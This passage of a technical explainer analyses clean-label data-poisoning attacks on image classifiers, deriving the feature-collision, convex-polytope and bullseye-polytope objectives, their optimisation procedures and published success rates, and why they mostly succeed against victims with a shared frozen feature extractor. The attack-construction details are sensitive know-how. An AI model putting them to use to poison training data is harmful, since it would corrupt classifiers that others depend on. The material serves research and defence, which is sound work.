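# Why feature-collision poisons transfer mainly to victims with a shared frozen feature extractor

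## Clean-label poisoning and the ways a victim can train

In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in the data that someone else, the victim, will use to train a machine-learning system. Feature-collision poisoning is a form of this attack aimed mostly at image classifiers. The attacker alters a few training photographs so slightly that their labels still look right, and a classifier trained on them mislabels one photograph that the attacker chose in advance.

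The success of clean-label poisoning depends heavily on how the victim trains. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) compared several poisoning attacks under common conditions, including bullseye polytope, a refinement of feature collision. When the victim froze the same network the attacker had used and trained only a linear classifier on top, bullseye polytope succeeded in 85% of trials. When the victim trained a network from random initial weights, it succeeded in about 2%. The poisons made up 1% of the training images in both cases, which meant 25 altered images against the frozen network and 500 against the networks trained from scratch.

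### A frog that should come out as a ship

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates poisoning that degrades a model on all inputs, often called indiscriminate, from targeted poisoning, which changes the model's answer on a few chosen inputs. A victim who checks test accuracy will usually notice an indiscriminate attack, but a targeted attack barely changes accuracy. In one experiment in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018), accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%.

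In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. In their example, the attacker wants the victim's classifier to label one frog photograph as a ship. This photograph, called the *target*, is not in the training set, and the attacker never alters it. In two better-known attacks, the attacker does alter the input. An evasion attacker modifies the input that the finished classifier sees, while a backdoor attacker poisons the training data and later adds a trigger pattern to the input. Sometimes the attacker cannot alter the input. Shafahi and colleagues mention a face-recognition system at a staffed security desk, and a retailer who wants a competitor's emails to land in the spam folder but cannot edit them.

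A *clean-label* attacker can't simply add the frog photograph to the training set with the label "ship", because someone else looks at each training image and labels it honestly. Instead, the attacker takes photographs of ships, the *base images*, changes their pixels a little, and releases them, for instance on a website where a scraping program will pick them up. The results still look like ships, so the annotator correctly labels them "ship". "Ship" is the *base class*, which is both the true class of the poisons and the wrong answer that the attacker wants for the frog. Shafahi and colleagues count a trial as a success only if the target gets exactly this label, so a frog classified as a truck is a failure.

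Zhu and colleagues altered five ships in a training set of 500 images, 50 from each class. That is one per cent of the data but a tenth of the ships, which is a large share for an attacker who can only post images and hope the victim collects them. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and checked the sources of the first hundred results. No single source supplied more than 14 of the hundred for any class, and for most classes the largest source supplied fewer than ten.

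The *perturbation budget* (ε) limits how much any pixel may change. Zhu and colleagues allowed a tenth of the full brightness range. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that a budget of this size could produce visibly noisy pictures, so they limited their own benchmark to 8 steps out of 255, about three per cent. "Clean-label" is therefore a matter of degree, and published success rates differ partly because researchers tolerated different amounts of visible damage.

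### The extractor and the head

An image classifier of the usual kind has two parts. A long stack of layers turns the pixels of an image *x* into a vector of numbers, its features. This stack is the *feature extractor*, written φ, and the vector is φ(*x*). In InceptionV3, a widely used network that Shafahi and colleagues attacked, the vector has 2,048 entries. The final layer is the *head*. It is linear: for each class *c* it has a weight vector *w*<sub>c</sub> and an offset *b*<sub>c</sub>, and it gives the image the score

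*w*<sub>c</sub> · φ(*x*) + *b*<sub>c</sub>.

The model predicts the class with the highest score, so it classifies the frog as a ship when the ship score is higher than the frog score and the eight others.

The head receives only the photograph's features, φ(*x*). Every possible head therefore gives the same label to two images with the same features, even if they look quite different to a person. Feature-collision attacks exploit this by searching for small pixel changes that leave a ship looking like a ship but move its features onto the frog's, or that place the features of several such ships around the frog's. A head that then learns to label the altered ships correctly is likely to label the frog as a ship too.

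A victim could train both the extractor and the head on their own data, but a good extractor takes many labelled images, which most people do not have. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common network of moderate size, on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. It reached 59.7% test accuracy when they trained it from scratch, and 80.4% when they took its extractor from a network already trained on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred classes, and trained only a new head. Zhu and colleagues describe this kind of reuse as common in industry wherever large labelled datasets are lacking.

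Reuse also helps the attacker. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that most people who build on a pre-trained network start from a standard public one, such as the models that ship with software libraries. The attacker can download the same file. Shafahi and colleagues rely on this when they assume that the attacker knows the victim's network, including its weights. This strong assumption is plausible because the weights are often public.

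### Three ways to train on the poisoned data

Suppose the victim has collected a dataset with the five altered ships in it. There are three things the victim might now do.

The training method that takes the least compute uses a *frozen extractor*. The victim runs every training image through a pre-trained φ and fits a head to the resulting vectors. Training doesn't change φ, so the features of the altered ships and the frog stay the same, and the altered ships can influence the result only through the head.

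In *end-to-end fine-tuning* the victim also starts from pre-trained weights, but training updates the extractor and the head together. The updates are usually small. Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.1 when they trained only the head and 0.0001 when they trained everything. Even so, φ changes, and by the end the altered ships and the frog may no longer have the features that the attacker arranged for them. The poisons contribute to this change because they are part of the data that the extractor is trained to fit. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the attack in the opening comparison, notes that this makes the outcome hard to predict even for an attacker who knows the starting weights exactly.

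*Training from scratch* begins with random weights, so there is no pre-trained extractor. The attacker has arranged the ships around the frog in the features of some other network, and the victim's network need not develop features in which that arrangement holds. The poisons are also present from the first step, while φ is being learned, whereas in fine-tuning they are introduced only after pre-training.

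### What the attacker knows

Researchers also sort these attacks by what the attacker knows about the victim's extractor. In the *white-box* setting the attacker knows both its architecture (the arrangement of layers) and its weights, in the *gray-box* setting only the architecture, and in the *black-box* setting neither. An attacker without the weights has to build poisons on *surrogates*, which are the attacker's own networks, and hope that the poisons also work on the victim's network.

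The frog-and-ship experiment had victims at two of these levels. Zhu and colleagues built one batch of poisons on 18 surrogates drawn from six architectures. The six gray-box victims had those same architectures but were trained from different random starting points. The two black-box victims had architectures missing from the surrogate set. In the main comparison, the surrogates were trained on the same images as the victims' extractors, so even the black-box attacker had some knowledge of the victims.

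These uses of "white-box" and "black-box" are not quite standard. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows the training data as well as the network. By that definition, much of the "white-box" work on feature collision is really gray-box, because its attacker knows the network but not the other images the victim will train on. Their black-box attacker may be able to query the model and see its answers, which the attacker of Zhu and colleagues cannot do. For feature collision, it matters only whether the attacker can compute φ for the ships and the frog as the victim's network will. This is normally impossible against a victim who trains from scratch, because the final φ does not exist yet when the attacker makes the poisons.

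### Shared is one thing, frozen another

The victim's extractor in the 85% result was both *shared* and *frozen*. It was shared because, before the victim started training, it had the same architecture and weights as the network on which the attacker built the poisons. It was frozen because the victim's training did not change it. An extractor can have either property without the other, since a victim can freeze an extractor that the attacker has never seen, or start from the attacker's exact weights and then update all of them.

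Crossing the two conditions gives four cases.

| | Extractor frozen during training | Extractor updated during training |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared at the start** | The altered ships and the frog have exactly the features the attacker computed. Only the head adapts. | The features match the attacker's at first, then drift. End-to-end fine-tuning of the attacker's own network. |
| **Not shared** | The features differ from the attacker's, but they stay put. Only the head adapts. | The features differ and also move. End-to-end fine-tuning of some other network, and training from scratch. |

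The 85% belongs in the top left cell and the 2% in the bottom right. The two results differ in both sharing and freezing, as well as in dataset size, number of poisons and training schedule. The gap between them needs explaining, but this comparison cannot show whether sharing or freezing is responsible.

In the same benchmark, bullseye polytope succeeded in 8.5% of trials against frozen extractors with architectures that the attacker had not used. This is the bottom left cell, which differs from the top left mainly in that the extractor is no longer shared. Most of the drop from 85% therefore occurs while the extractor is still frozen. This does not show that freezing hardly matters, because the benchmark has no victims in the top right cell, where the extractor starts out shared and then changes, and a success rate of 8.5% has little further to fall. The attack also does not always fail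 against networks trained from scratch, since it succeeded in 44% of trials against such networks on TinyImageNet, a different image collection.

Papers in this field use terms inconsistently, which makes it easy to lose track of which cell a result belongs to. Zhu and colleagues reserve "transfer learning" for victims with a frozen extractor. Aghakhani and colleagues use it for both frozen and fine-tuned victims, which they call "linear" and "end-to-end" transfer learning. Shafahi and colleagues write of "end-to-end training", which sounds like training from scratch, but their network started from pre-trained weights and trained for only ten more epochs (passes through the data). The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) uses "fine-tuning" for training only the classifier on top of a frozen extractor, nearly the reverse of what many readers would expect. Zhu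 and colleagues use "target class" for "ship", the class the attacker wants the model to assign to the target image of a frog, not the image's true class.

An attack *transfers* when poisons built on one network work on a victim with a different network. This does not require transfer learning, since poisons can transfer to a victim who trains from scratch. In the 85% result, the victim did transfer learning in the strictest sense, but the poisons did not have to transfer to another extractor.

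## How the three attacks build their poisons

To build a poison, the attacker keeps the surrogate's weights fixed and adjusts the image's pixels, the reverse of ordinary training. The attacker calculates how a small change to each pixel would move the image's features, changes the pixels slightly to bring those features closer to where the attacker wants them, and repeats this up to several thousand times. Feature collision, convex polytope and bullseye polytope all work this way, but they differ in where the poisons' features should lie relative to the target's.

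### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues build each poison on its own. Let *t* be the target (the frog), *b* a base image (a ship) and *x* the poison under construction. The attacker looks for the *x* that minimises

‖φ(*x*) − φ(*t*)‖² + β‖*x* − *b*‖².

The first term is the squared distance between the poison and the frog in feature space, and the second is the squared distance between the poison and the original ship in pixels. An untouched ship makes the second term zero but leaves the first large, while a copy of the frog does the opposite. A larger β makes the poison look more like the original ship, but its features then match the frog's less closely.

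The search starts from the unaltered ship and alternates two steps, where η is the step size:

*x̂* = *x* − η∇‖φ(*x*) − φ(*t*)‖²

new *x* = (*x̂* + ηβ*b*) / (1 + ηβ)

The first step moves the image towards the frog's features without regard to how the image looks. The second step pulls the result back towards the ship by taking a weighted average of the two. If ηβ is 0.01, this step undoes about one per cent of the change made so far.

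In their InceptionV3 experiment on dog and fish photographs, Shafahi and colleagues ran at most 1,000 rounds, stopping early if the poison came within 3 units of the target in feature space. They took that threshold from the smallest distance between any two training images. For a smaller CIFAR-10 network, they used 12,000 rounds.

The β term discourages large changes but doesn't forbid them. It penalizes the total change across the image, so a few pixels can still change a great deal. De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, note that the penalty cannot guarantee a poison that still looks like its label, and they prefer a hard cap on every pixel. Shafahi and colleagues had already tried replacing the β term with such a cap. They clipped each pixel to within 2 steps out of 255 of its original value after every update, and the attack still succeeded in every dog-and-fish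 trial. The victim in those trials had a frozen extractor identical to the attacker's, which is the easiest case for the attack.

Collision also demands a lot of each image, since every entry of the feature vector has to match. Zhu and colleagues count this as hundreds to thousands of constraints per poison. The number grows when the attacker does not have the victim's weights and wants a collision in several surrogates at once. For *m* surrogates φ<sub>1</sub>, …, φ<sub>m</sub> and *k* poisons *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>k</sub>, their ensemble version of collision minimises

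Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> ‖φ<sub>i</sub>(*x*<sub>j</sub>) − φ<sub>i</sub>(*t*)‖² / ‖φ<sub>i</sub>(*t*)‖².

Here *i* runs over the surrogates and *j* over the poisons. The division keeps networks with longer or larger feature vectors from dominating the sum. Even with only 200 features each, 18 surrogates would impose 3,600 conditions on every poison, more than the 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values that can be adjusted in a CIFAR-10 image.

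Zhu and colleagues found that, under so many constraints, the optimisation often makes the target visible in the poison. When they altered pictures of hooks to collide with a picture of a fish, one poison showed the fish's tail and another showed almost the whole fish, which a human annotator could notice. They also expected collisions to transfer poorly, because an image that matches the target in several surrogates may not match it in a network the attacker has never seen.

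### Convex polytope

Convex polytope was meant to repair both faults by asking for less. The individual poisons no longer have to match the target, as long as some weighted average of them does. This is enough because a linear head that gives all the poisons one label must give the same label to every point in their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages with non-negative weights that sum to one. Zhu and colleagues minimise

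½ Σ<sub>i</sub> ‖φ<sub>i</sub>(*t*) − Σ<sub>j</sub> α<sub>ij</sub> φ<sub>i</sub>(*x*<sub>j</sub>)‖² / ‖φ<sub>i</sub>(*t*)‖²

subject to α<sub>ij</sub> ≥ 0 and Σ<sub>j</sub> α<sub>ij</sub> = 1 for every surrogate *i*, with every pixel of *x*<sub>j</sub> within ε of the same pixel in its base image *b*<sub>j</sub>.

The inner sum, Σ<sub>j</sub> α<sub>ij</sub> φ<sub>i</sub>(*x*<sub>j</sub>), is a point in the hull of the poisons. Its distance from φ<sub>i</sub>(*t*) is the *residual* in surrogate *i*, and the objective adds up the squared residuals after the same normalisation as before. Each surrogate has its own weights α<sub>ij</sub>, so the frog may lie close to the first ship in one network and halfway between the third and fourth in another, and both arrangements count as success. The cap ε replaces the β penalty.

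In a network with 2,048 features, making five poisons collide with the target requires satisfying 5 × 2,048 = 10,240 equations. Convex polytope requires only 2,048, and the attacker can satisfy them by adjusting the weights that combine the poisons as well as the pixels.

The algorithm alternates between weights and images:

1. With the images fixed, find the best weights for each surrogate. This takes repeated gradient steps, each followed by a projection that makes the weights non-negative and restores their sum to one.
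2. With the weights fixed, take a single gradient step on the pixels of all the poisons.
3. Clip every pixel to within ε of the base image.

Zhu and colleagues run up to 4,000 rounds, starting each search for weights from the previous round's answer.

Their 18 surrogates include three networks of each architecture, trained with different rates of *dropout*, which randomly switches off some of a network's units. They leave dropout on while building the poisons, so each surrogate computes slightly different features every time and acts like many networks without using more memory. Other experiments use 12 surrogates from four architectures. The victims train without dropout. In the main benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, the attacker has just one surrogate, so *m* is 1.

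The looser objective also has a weakness, which Aghakhani and colleagues identified. Suppose an extractor produces a single number, the target's feature is 0, and two poisons have features −1 and 3. Weights of ¾ and ¼ give an average of 0, so the loss is zero and the optimisation has nothing left to improve. The loss would also be zero with the first poison at −0.001, but the target would then be barely inside the hull, and a slightly different network could easily put it outside.

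The weights also start out equal, but Aghakhani and colleagues observed that they begin to skew right away, because each update favours the poisons that are already closer to the target. In the formula, the gradient that surrogate *i* contributes to the image of poison *j* is proportional to α<sub>ij</sub>, so a poison whose weight has dropped to zero in some surrogate receives no gradient from that surrogate in the next step.

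### Bullseye polytope

Aghakhani and colleagues removed the search for weights and set every weight to 1/*k*. Apart from a constant factor, the objective becomes

Σ<sub>i</sub> ‖φ<sub>i</sub>(*t*) − (1/*k*) Σ<sub>j</sub> φ<sub>i</sub>(*x*<sub>j</sub>)‖² / ‖φ<sub>i</sub>(*t*)‖²

with the same cap on the pixels. The target now has to coincide with the plain average of the poisons. In the one-number example, the average of −1 and 3 is 1, so the loss is 1 and the optimisation continues until the two poisons lie equally far from the target on opposite sides. It could also end with both poisons on top of the target, since nothing in the objective keeps them apart.

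Fixed weights make the objective harder to satisfy when dropout keeps changing the features, because the weights can no longer shift to compensate. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore compute each poison's features several times per round and average them. They call the method BP-3x when they compute the features three times and BP-5x when they compute them five times.

Bullseye made convex polytope's weights both fixed and equal. To find out which change mattered, Aghakhani and colleagues ran the attack with nine other sets of fixed, positive weights. They ranked the sets by entropy, −Σ<sub>j</sub> α<sub>j</sub> log₂ α<sub>j</sub>, which is zero when one poison has all the weight and reaches its maximum when the weights are equal. For five poisons the maximum is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. Across the ten versions, success generally rose with entropy, especially against black-box victims,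 which suggests that making the weights equal mattered. Convex polytope's weights settled at an average of about 1.70 bits, roughly the entropy of equal weights on a little over three poisons.

This is good evidence for centring, though entropy is only a stand-in for the distance between the target and the edge of the hull. Aghakhani and colleagues add a much weaker theoretical argument. The victim shuffles the training data, so the trained model's prediction for the frog should not depend on the order of the poisons. According to a theorem about functions of sets, one can write any such function in terms of the average of some embedding of the set's members. If that embedding were φ, only the average of the poisons' features would matter, and equal weights would lose nothing. They acknowledge this is not a formal proof, because the embedding in the theorem may not be φ. Even with a frozen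 extractor, the argument has a gap, because a linear head depends on each poison's features, so two sets of poisons with the same average can produce different heads.

Equal weights also make the attack much faster. With 18 surrogates and five poisons, 4,000 iterations took an average of 1,002 minutes for convex polytope and 47 for bullseye polytope. BP-3x took 88 minutes and BP-5x took 141. The gap was wider with ten poisons, where 800 iterations took 603 minutes for convex polytope and seven for bullseye polytope.

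Aghakhani and colleagues timed the released convex polytope code and found that the search for weights took about 15 of roughly 17 hours on a graphics processor. Much of that time went on projecting the weights and checking after every small update whether the loss had fallen. Zhu and colleagues had expected the search to take little compute, because there are only five weights per surrogate, while every update to the images requires a backward pass through all the networks. Aghakhani and colleagues thought the code could be made faster, but left it alone to avoid lowering the attack's success rate. Some of the 21-fold difference therefore comes from how convex polytope was implemented.

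*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey, presents this as the problem bullseye was designed to solve, but the target's position was an equal motive. Later researchers have often skipped convex polytope. De Gaspari and colleagues call bullseye a strict improvement and test their defence only against the newer attack. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, test theirs against seven attacks, including feature collision and bullseye but not convex polytope.

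### Is ensemble collision a special case of convex polytope?

Zhu and colleagues' ensemble version of feature collision measures a separate distance from the target to each poison and adds these distances up. Convex polytope with every weight fixed at 1/*k* gives the bullseye objective, which measures one distance per surrogate, from the target to the average of the poisons. Zhu and colleagues write that the two are the same, but Aghakhani and colleagues correctly say they are not.

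The example with poisons at −1 and 3 shows the difference. Ensemble collision has a loss of 1² + 3² = 10, or 5 per poison. Bullseye has a loss of 1, and convex polytope has a loss of 0. For any number of poisons in one surrogate, with φ̄ standing for the average of their features,

(1/*k*) Σ<sub>j</sub> ‖φ(*x*<sub>j</sub>) − φ(*t*)‖² = ‖φ̄ − φ(*t*)‖² + (1/*k*) Σ<sub>j</sub> ‖φ(*x*<sub>j</sub>) − φ̄‖².

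The left side is the ensemble collision loss per poison, without the normalisation. The first term on the right is the bullseye loss, and the second is a penalty for how widely the poisons are spread around their own average. In the example, 5 = 1 + 4. The two losses are equal only when there is no spread, as with a single poison.

Aghakhani and colleagues call the collision terms decoupled because no term involves more than one poison. An attacker could therefore build five colliding poisons in five separate runs and get the same result. But in bullseye and convex polytope, moving one poison changes where the others must be.

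The mistake does not undermine Zhu and colleagues' case for a looser objective. Any set of poisons that brings the collision loss to zero also brings the convex polytope loss to zero, but the reverse is false. This does not settle whether the looser objective makes a better attack. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that the original comparison used a hard pixel cap for convex polytope and a soft penalty for collision. They gave both attacks the same hard cap and tested them on a victim that used the attacker's own feature extractor, frozen.

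| Poisons among 2,500 training images | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22% | 33% |
| 50 | 23% | 24% |
| 100 | 59% | 38% |
| 250 | 93% | 49% |

Convex polytope did better than collision with few poisons but worse with many, although using 250 poisons means altering every training image in the base class. The ensemble version of collision also did better at 250 poisons, with 79% against 47% for convex polytope. Collision probably does better with many poisons because it puts every poison close to the target, whereas convex polytope can reach a low loss with a few well-placed poisons and leave the rest far away, where they have less influence on the head.

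### What the objectives leave out

The attacker's full task is a *bilevel* problem, one optimisation inside another. The attacker chooses the poison images, the victim trains a model on data that includes them, and the attacker's loss depends on that model. Cinà and colleagues describe feature collision as a heuristic that avoids solving this problem. The attacker arranges the poisons' features and relies on the victim's training to produce the intended misclassification.

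Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) keep part of the inner problem in *MetaPoison*. Their method simulates two steps of training on the poisoned data, measures how close the resulting network is to mislabelling the target, and traces that result back to the pixels. It does this on 24 surrogate networks at different stages of training, so that the poisons should work whenever the victim encounters them. This more realistic simulation need not take more computation. Excluding the initial training of the surrogates, Huang and colleagues count 5,760 forward and backward passes per poison, against 12,000 for the CIFAR-10 poisons of Shafahi and colleagues.

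Feature collision, convex polytope and bullseye polytope contain no such simulated step. Their formulas include the poisons, the target and the surrogates' features, but not the victim's other training images, learning rate or weight updates, so they do not capture any change to φ during the victim's training. A larger ensemble or more dropout gives the attacker more versions of φ, but none that has been trained on the poisons. The multi-layer variants, which apply the polytope objectives at several depths of each surrogate, also use surrogates that have not been trained on the poisons.

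## What linear geometry guarantees, and when the guarantee lapses

None of the three attacks simulates the victim's training, so the attacker needs another reason to expect a head trained on the altered ships to mislabel the frog. If a poison's features match the frog's exactly, every head gives both the same label. For poisons whose features only surround the frog's, Zhu and colleagues prove a theorem, Proposition 1. It covers every linear head, whatever the victim's learning rate or other training images, but it depends on conditions that some victims do not meet.

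### Proposition 1 and its proof

Let *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>k</sub> be the poisons and *t* the target. According to the proposition, these two statements are equivalent:

1. Every linear head that labels all the poisons "ship" also labels the target "ship".
2. The target's features lie in the convex hull of the poisons' features. That is, φ(*t*) = Σ<sub>j</sub> α<sub>j</sub> φ(*x*<sub>j</sub>) for some weights α<sub>j</sub> ≥ 0 that sum to one.

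To see that 2 implies 1, take a rival class, say "frog", and subtract its score from the ship score. The difference is again linear,

*s*(*z*) = *w* · *z* + *b*,

where *w* is the difference between the two weight vectors and *b* the difference between the two offsets. The head prefers "ship" to "frog" wherever *s* is positive. Because the weights α<sub>j</sub> sum to one,

*s*(φ(*t*)) = Σ<sub>j</sub> α<sub>j</sub> *s*(φ(*x*<sub>j</sub>)).

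The target's score is therefore a weighted average of the poisons' scores, which are all positive, so it is positive too. The same argument works for the other eight rival classes, so the head labels the target "ship".

To see that 1 implies 2, suppose that φ(*t*) lies outside the hull. It is enough to find one head that labels every poison "ship" and the target "frog". Let *u* be the point of the hull closest to φ(*t*), and let *v* = *u* − φ(*t*). A straight path from *u* to any poison stays inside the hull, so no point on it is closer to the target than *u* is. Half the squared distance to the target therefore cannot start to fall along the path. Its initial rate of change is *v* · (φ(*x*<sub>j</sub>) − *u*), which gives

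*v* · (φ(*x*<sub>j</sub>) − *u*) ≥ 0 for every poison.

The score *s*(*z*) = *v* · (*z* − *u*) + ½‖*v*‖² is at least ½‖*v*‖² for every poison and −½‖*v*‖² for the target. Its boundary is a hyperplane halfway between the target and the hull, perpendicular to the line joining them. A complete ten-class head can give "ship" the score *s*, "frog" a constant 0 and the other eight classes a constant −1.

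Zhu and colleagues' proof follows the same route but has two problems, neither of which affects the result. First, they set the rate of change to zero, then write one line later that it is at least zero. Only the second statement is right, because the distance can grow immediately if *u* is a corner of the hull. Second, their separating hyperplane passes through *u*, so a poison could score zero. Moving the hyperplane halfway towards the target removes the tie.

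The second half of the proposition considers only the poisons' constraints on the head, but a real head must also fit the clean images. Suppose each image has a single feature, with a clean frog at 0, one poison labeled "ship" at 3 and the target at 5. The target is outside the poisons' hull, which is just the point 3. Yet any linear head that classifies both training images correctly has a ship score that increases with the feature, so it also labels the target "ship". The attack may therefore still succeed on a target outside the hull, although success is no longer guaranteed.

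### What the victim has to do

The guarantee holds only if the same φ is used when the attacker makes the poisons, when the victim trains the head, and when the finished model classifies the target. If the extractors differ, the target may be inside the hull under one and outside it under another.

The guarantee also requires the head to be linear. If two poisons have features −1 and 3 and the target's feature is 0, a head with a hidden layer can learn to label both poisons "ship" and the target "frog". If a poison's feature exactly matches the target's, even a nonlinear head must give both the same label.

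Finally, the head must classify the poisons as "ship". Zhu and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a "rational victim" fits the training set closely, because accuracy on new images often keeps improving after the training loss levels off. In their experiments, they chose learning rates that made the victims overfit.

Shafahi and colleagues support the assumption by comparing the number of weights with the number of training examples. Their dog-and-fish head had 2,048 weights and 1,801 training examples (900 dogs, 900 fish and one poison). Requiring a particular score on each example gives 1,801 equations in 2,048 unknowns, and they conclude that overfitting is certain as long as no image appears twice. This guarantee also requires the feature vectors to be linearly independent, which distinct images do not ensure. In practice, the head classified every training example correctly,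 with a training loss below 0.00001.

They extend the count to three classes by comparing 3 × 2,048 weights with 2,700 examples, but this is too generous because each class has only its own 2,048 weights to score all 2,700 examples. The head still fitted every example, and the attack succeeded on all 100 targets they tried. In the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, the head had 2,500 training images and only 512 features per image, so this kind of count doesn't guarantee that it could fit the poisons.

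Victims sometimes fail to fit the poisons. Aghakhani and colleagues measured how often victims whose frozen extractors differed from every surrogate gave bullseye poisons their correct label. With five poisons and a perturbation budget of 0.1, the figure was 84%. It was 82% with three poisons and 89% with ten. They traced most failed attacks to clean frog images that lay close to the target in the victim's feature space. In most of these cases, the victim also labelled some of the poisons "frog".

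The attack can also fail when the victim fits the poisons. When Aghakhani and colleagues cut the perturbation budget to 0.01, the victims labelled 96% of the poisons correctly, but the attack succeeded in only 4.5% of trials. Such small changes presumably left the poisons among the ordinary ships, where they were easy to fit but too far from the frog to affect its label.

### How much error the head tolerates

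In practice the target rarely lies exactly in the hull, so we need to know how far outside it can be for the attack to still work. For a single poison, Zhu and colleagues state in words that the attack works if the poison is closer to the target than to the decision boundary. For several poisons, they say only that it works if the residual is small enough. The averaging step in the proof gives an explicit threshold, which their paper does not include.

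Choose any weights α<sub>j</sub> and write the target's features as the weighted average of the poisons plus an error:

φ(*t*) = Σ<sub>j</sub> α<sub>j</sub> φ(*x*<sub>j</sub>) + *r*.

The length ‖*r*‖ is the residual. Let *m* be the smallest score *s* of any poison. Then

*s*(φ(*t*)) = Σ<sub>j</sub> α<sub>j</sub> *s*(φ(*x*<sub>j</sub>)) + *w* · *r* ≥ *m* − ‖*w*‖‖*r*‖.

The classifier still labels the target "ship" if ‖*r*‖ is less than *m*/‖*w*‖, the distance from the boundary to the nearest poison. With ten classes, this must hold for the boundary between "ship" and each of the other nine.

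The bound is pessimistic in two ways. It replaces the average poison score with the smallest, although a head can mislabel one poison and still have a positive average. It also assumes that the error points straight at the boundary. An error parallel to the boundary does no harm, and a random error in 2,048 dimensions is nearly parallel to it, typically with only about 1/45 of its length (one over the square root of 2,048) along *w*. However, an error that training produces may not be random.

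The bound also explains why having more weights than training examples does not by itself protect the target. Adding the target to the 1,801 training examples of Shafahi and colleagues makes 1,802, still fewer than the head's 2,048 weights. If those 1,802 feature vectors are linearly independent, some head fits every training image, including the poison, and still labels the target correctly. But when the poison and the target are very close together, that head needs a very large ‖*w*‖ for its score to change sign between them. The attack succeeded on all 1,099 targets in the two-class experiment, so ordinary training evidently did not produce such heads.

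### When training moves the features

Suppose the victim starts from the attacker's extractor and then updates it. Write δ(*x*) for the change in an image's features between the start and the end of training. With the same weights α<sub>j</sub>, the error vector becomes

*r* + δ(*t*) − Σ<sub>j</sub> α<sub>j</sub> δ(*x*<sub>j</sub>).

Features can move a long way without breaking the arrangement, as long as the target moves with the weighted average of the poisons. For example, shifting or rotating the whole feature space doesn't change the target's position relative to the poisons, so a target inside their convex hull stays inside it. The arrangement breaks when the poisons move and the target doesn't.

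A made-up two-dimensional example shows this happening. Three poisons surround the target, which sits exactly at their average. The example also includes two clean frogs and one clean ship, whose features do not move. The head's ship score minus its frog score is *x* − 1 before retraining and *x* − 6 after, where *x* is the horizontal coordinate.

| | Features before | Score *x* − 1 | Features after | Score *x* − 6 |
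|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | (2, 0) | +1 | (7, 0) | +1 |
| Poison | (4, 0) | +3 | (9, 0) | +3 |
| Poison | (3, 3) | +2 | (8, 3) | +2 |
| Clean ship | (8, 1) | +7 | (8, 1) | +2 |
| Clean frog | (0, 0) | −1 | (0, 0) | −6 |
| Clean frog | (0, 1) | −1 | (0, 1) | −6 |
| Target (a frog) | (3, 1) | +2 | (3.5, 1) | −2.5 |

Both heads label all six training images correctly. Before retraining, the target scores +2, the average of +1, +3 and +2, and the head classifies it as a ship. Every other linear head that fits the poisons would also classify it as a ship.

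Retraining then moves each poison five units to the right, among the ordinary ships, but moves the target only half a unit. The poisons' average is now (8, 1), so the error vector is (−4.5, 0). The average poison score is still +2, so the target's score is 2 − 4.5 = −2.5, and the head classifies it as a frog. If the target had also moved five units, it would be at (8, 1) with a score of +2, and the attack would still have worked.

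The old head, *x* − 1, would also fit all the training images after retraining, and it would still classify the target as a ship, with a score of +2.5. A boundary halfway between the frogs and the nearest poison, at *x* = 3.5, would pass through the target. So the outcome depends on which boundary the victim's training produces, because the geometry of the poisons no longer determines it.

There is a reason to expect poisons and target to move differently. The victim trains on the poisons and not on the target. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analyse a simple model in which the extractor is a matrix *B* and the head a vector *v*, so that the output for an input *x* is *v* · *Bx*. For squared error, their gradient formula implies that one training step of size η changes the features of *any* input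 *x* by

δ(*x*) = 2η *v* Σ<sub>i</sub> *e*<sub>i</sub> (*x*<sub>i</sub> · *x*),

where *i* runs over the training images and *e*<sub>i</sub> is the amount by which the output for image *i* falls short of its label.

In this model, an input's features move only along *v*, the direction in which the head's score changes fastest, which is the worst case in the bound above. How far they move depends on how strongly the input overlaps, pixel by pixel, with the training images that the model still gets wrong. A poison overlaps completely with itself, so its own error pushes it towards its correct label. The target frog gets no such push from itself, and a poison that still looks like a ship may share few pixel values with it. Even if the two images' features match, updates to the extractor can move them by different amounts because their pixels differ.

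Kumar and colleagues analyze a slightly different case, inputs unlike the training data. In their model, the features of an input at right angles to all the training images do not move, however small the learning rate. In experiments with deep networks, they found that fine-tuning changed the features of inputs from the training distribution more than those of other inputs. The frog in a poisoning attack is an intermediate case. It is not in the training set, but other frogs are, and training on them can move its features along with theirs, away from those of the ships. The result makes unequal movement plausible in a poisoned network, but Kumar and colleagues did not measure it there.

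Training the head first, with the extractor frozen, and then training the whole network should leave a victim more exposed than ordinary fine-tuning from the same weights. Once the head fits the data, the errors *e*<sub>i</sub> in the formula are small, so the extractor changes little. Kumar and colleagues found that features changed 10 to 100 times less with this method than with ordinary fine-tuning. On poisoned data, the first stage would produce the usual vulnerable frozen-extractor victim. If its head fitted the poisons by mislabelling the frog, the second stage would do little to correct that.

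### When the victim freezes another network

If a victim freezes a different extractor, its features don't drift, so every δ is zero. But if the target starts outside the hull in the victim's feature space, it stays outside.

Not every difference between networks matters. Suppose the victim's features are a linear transformation of the attacker's, φ′(*x*) = *A*φ(*x*) + *a*. Then the same weights still work:

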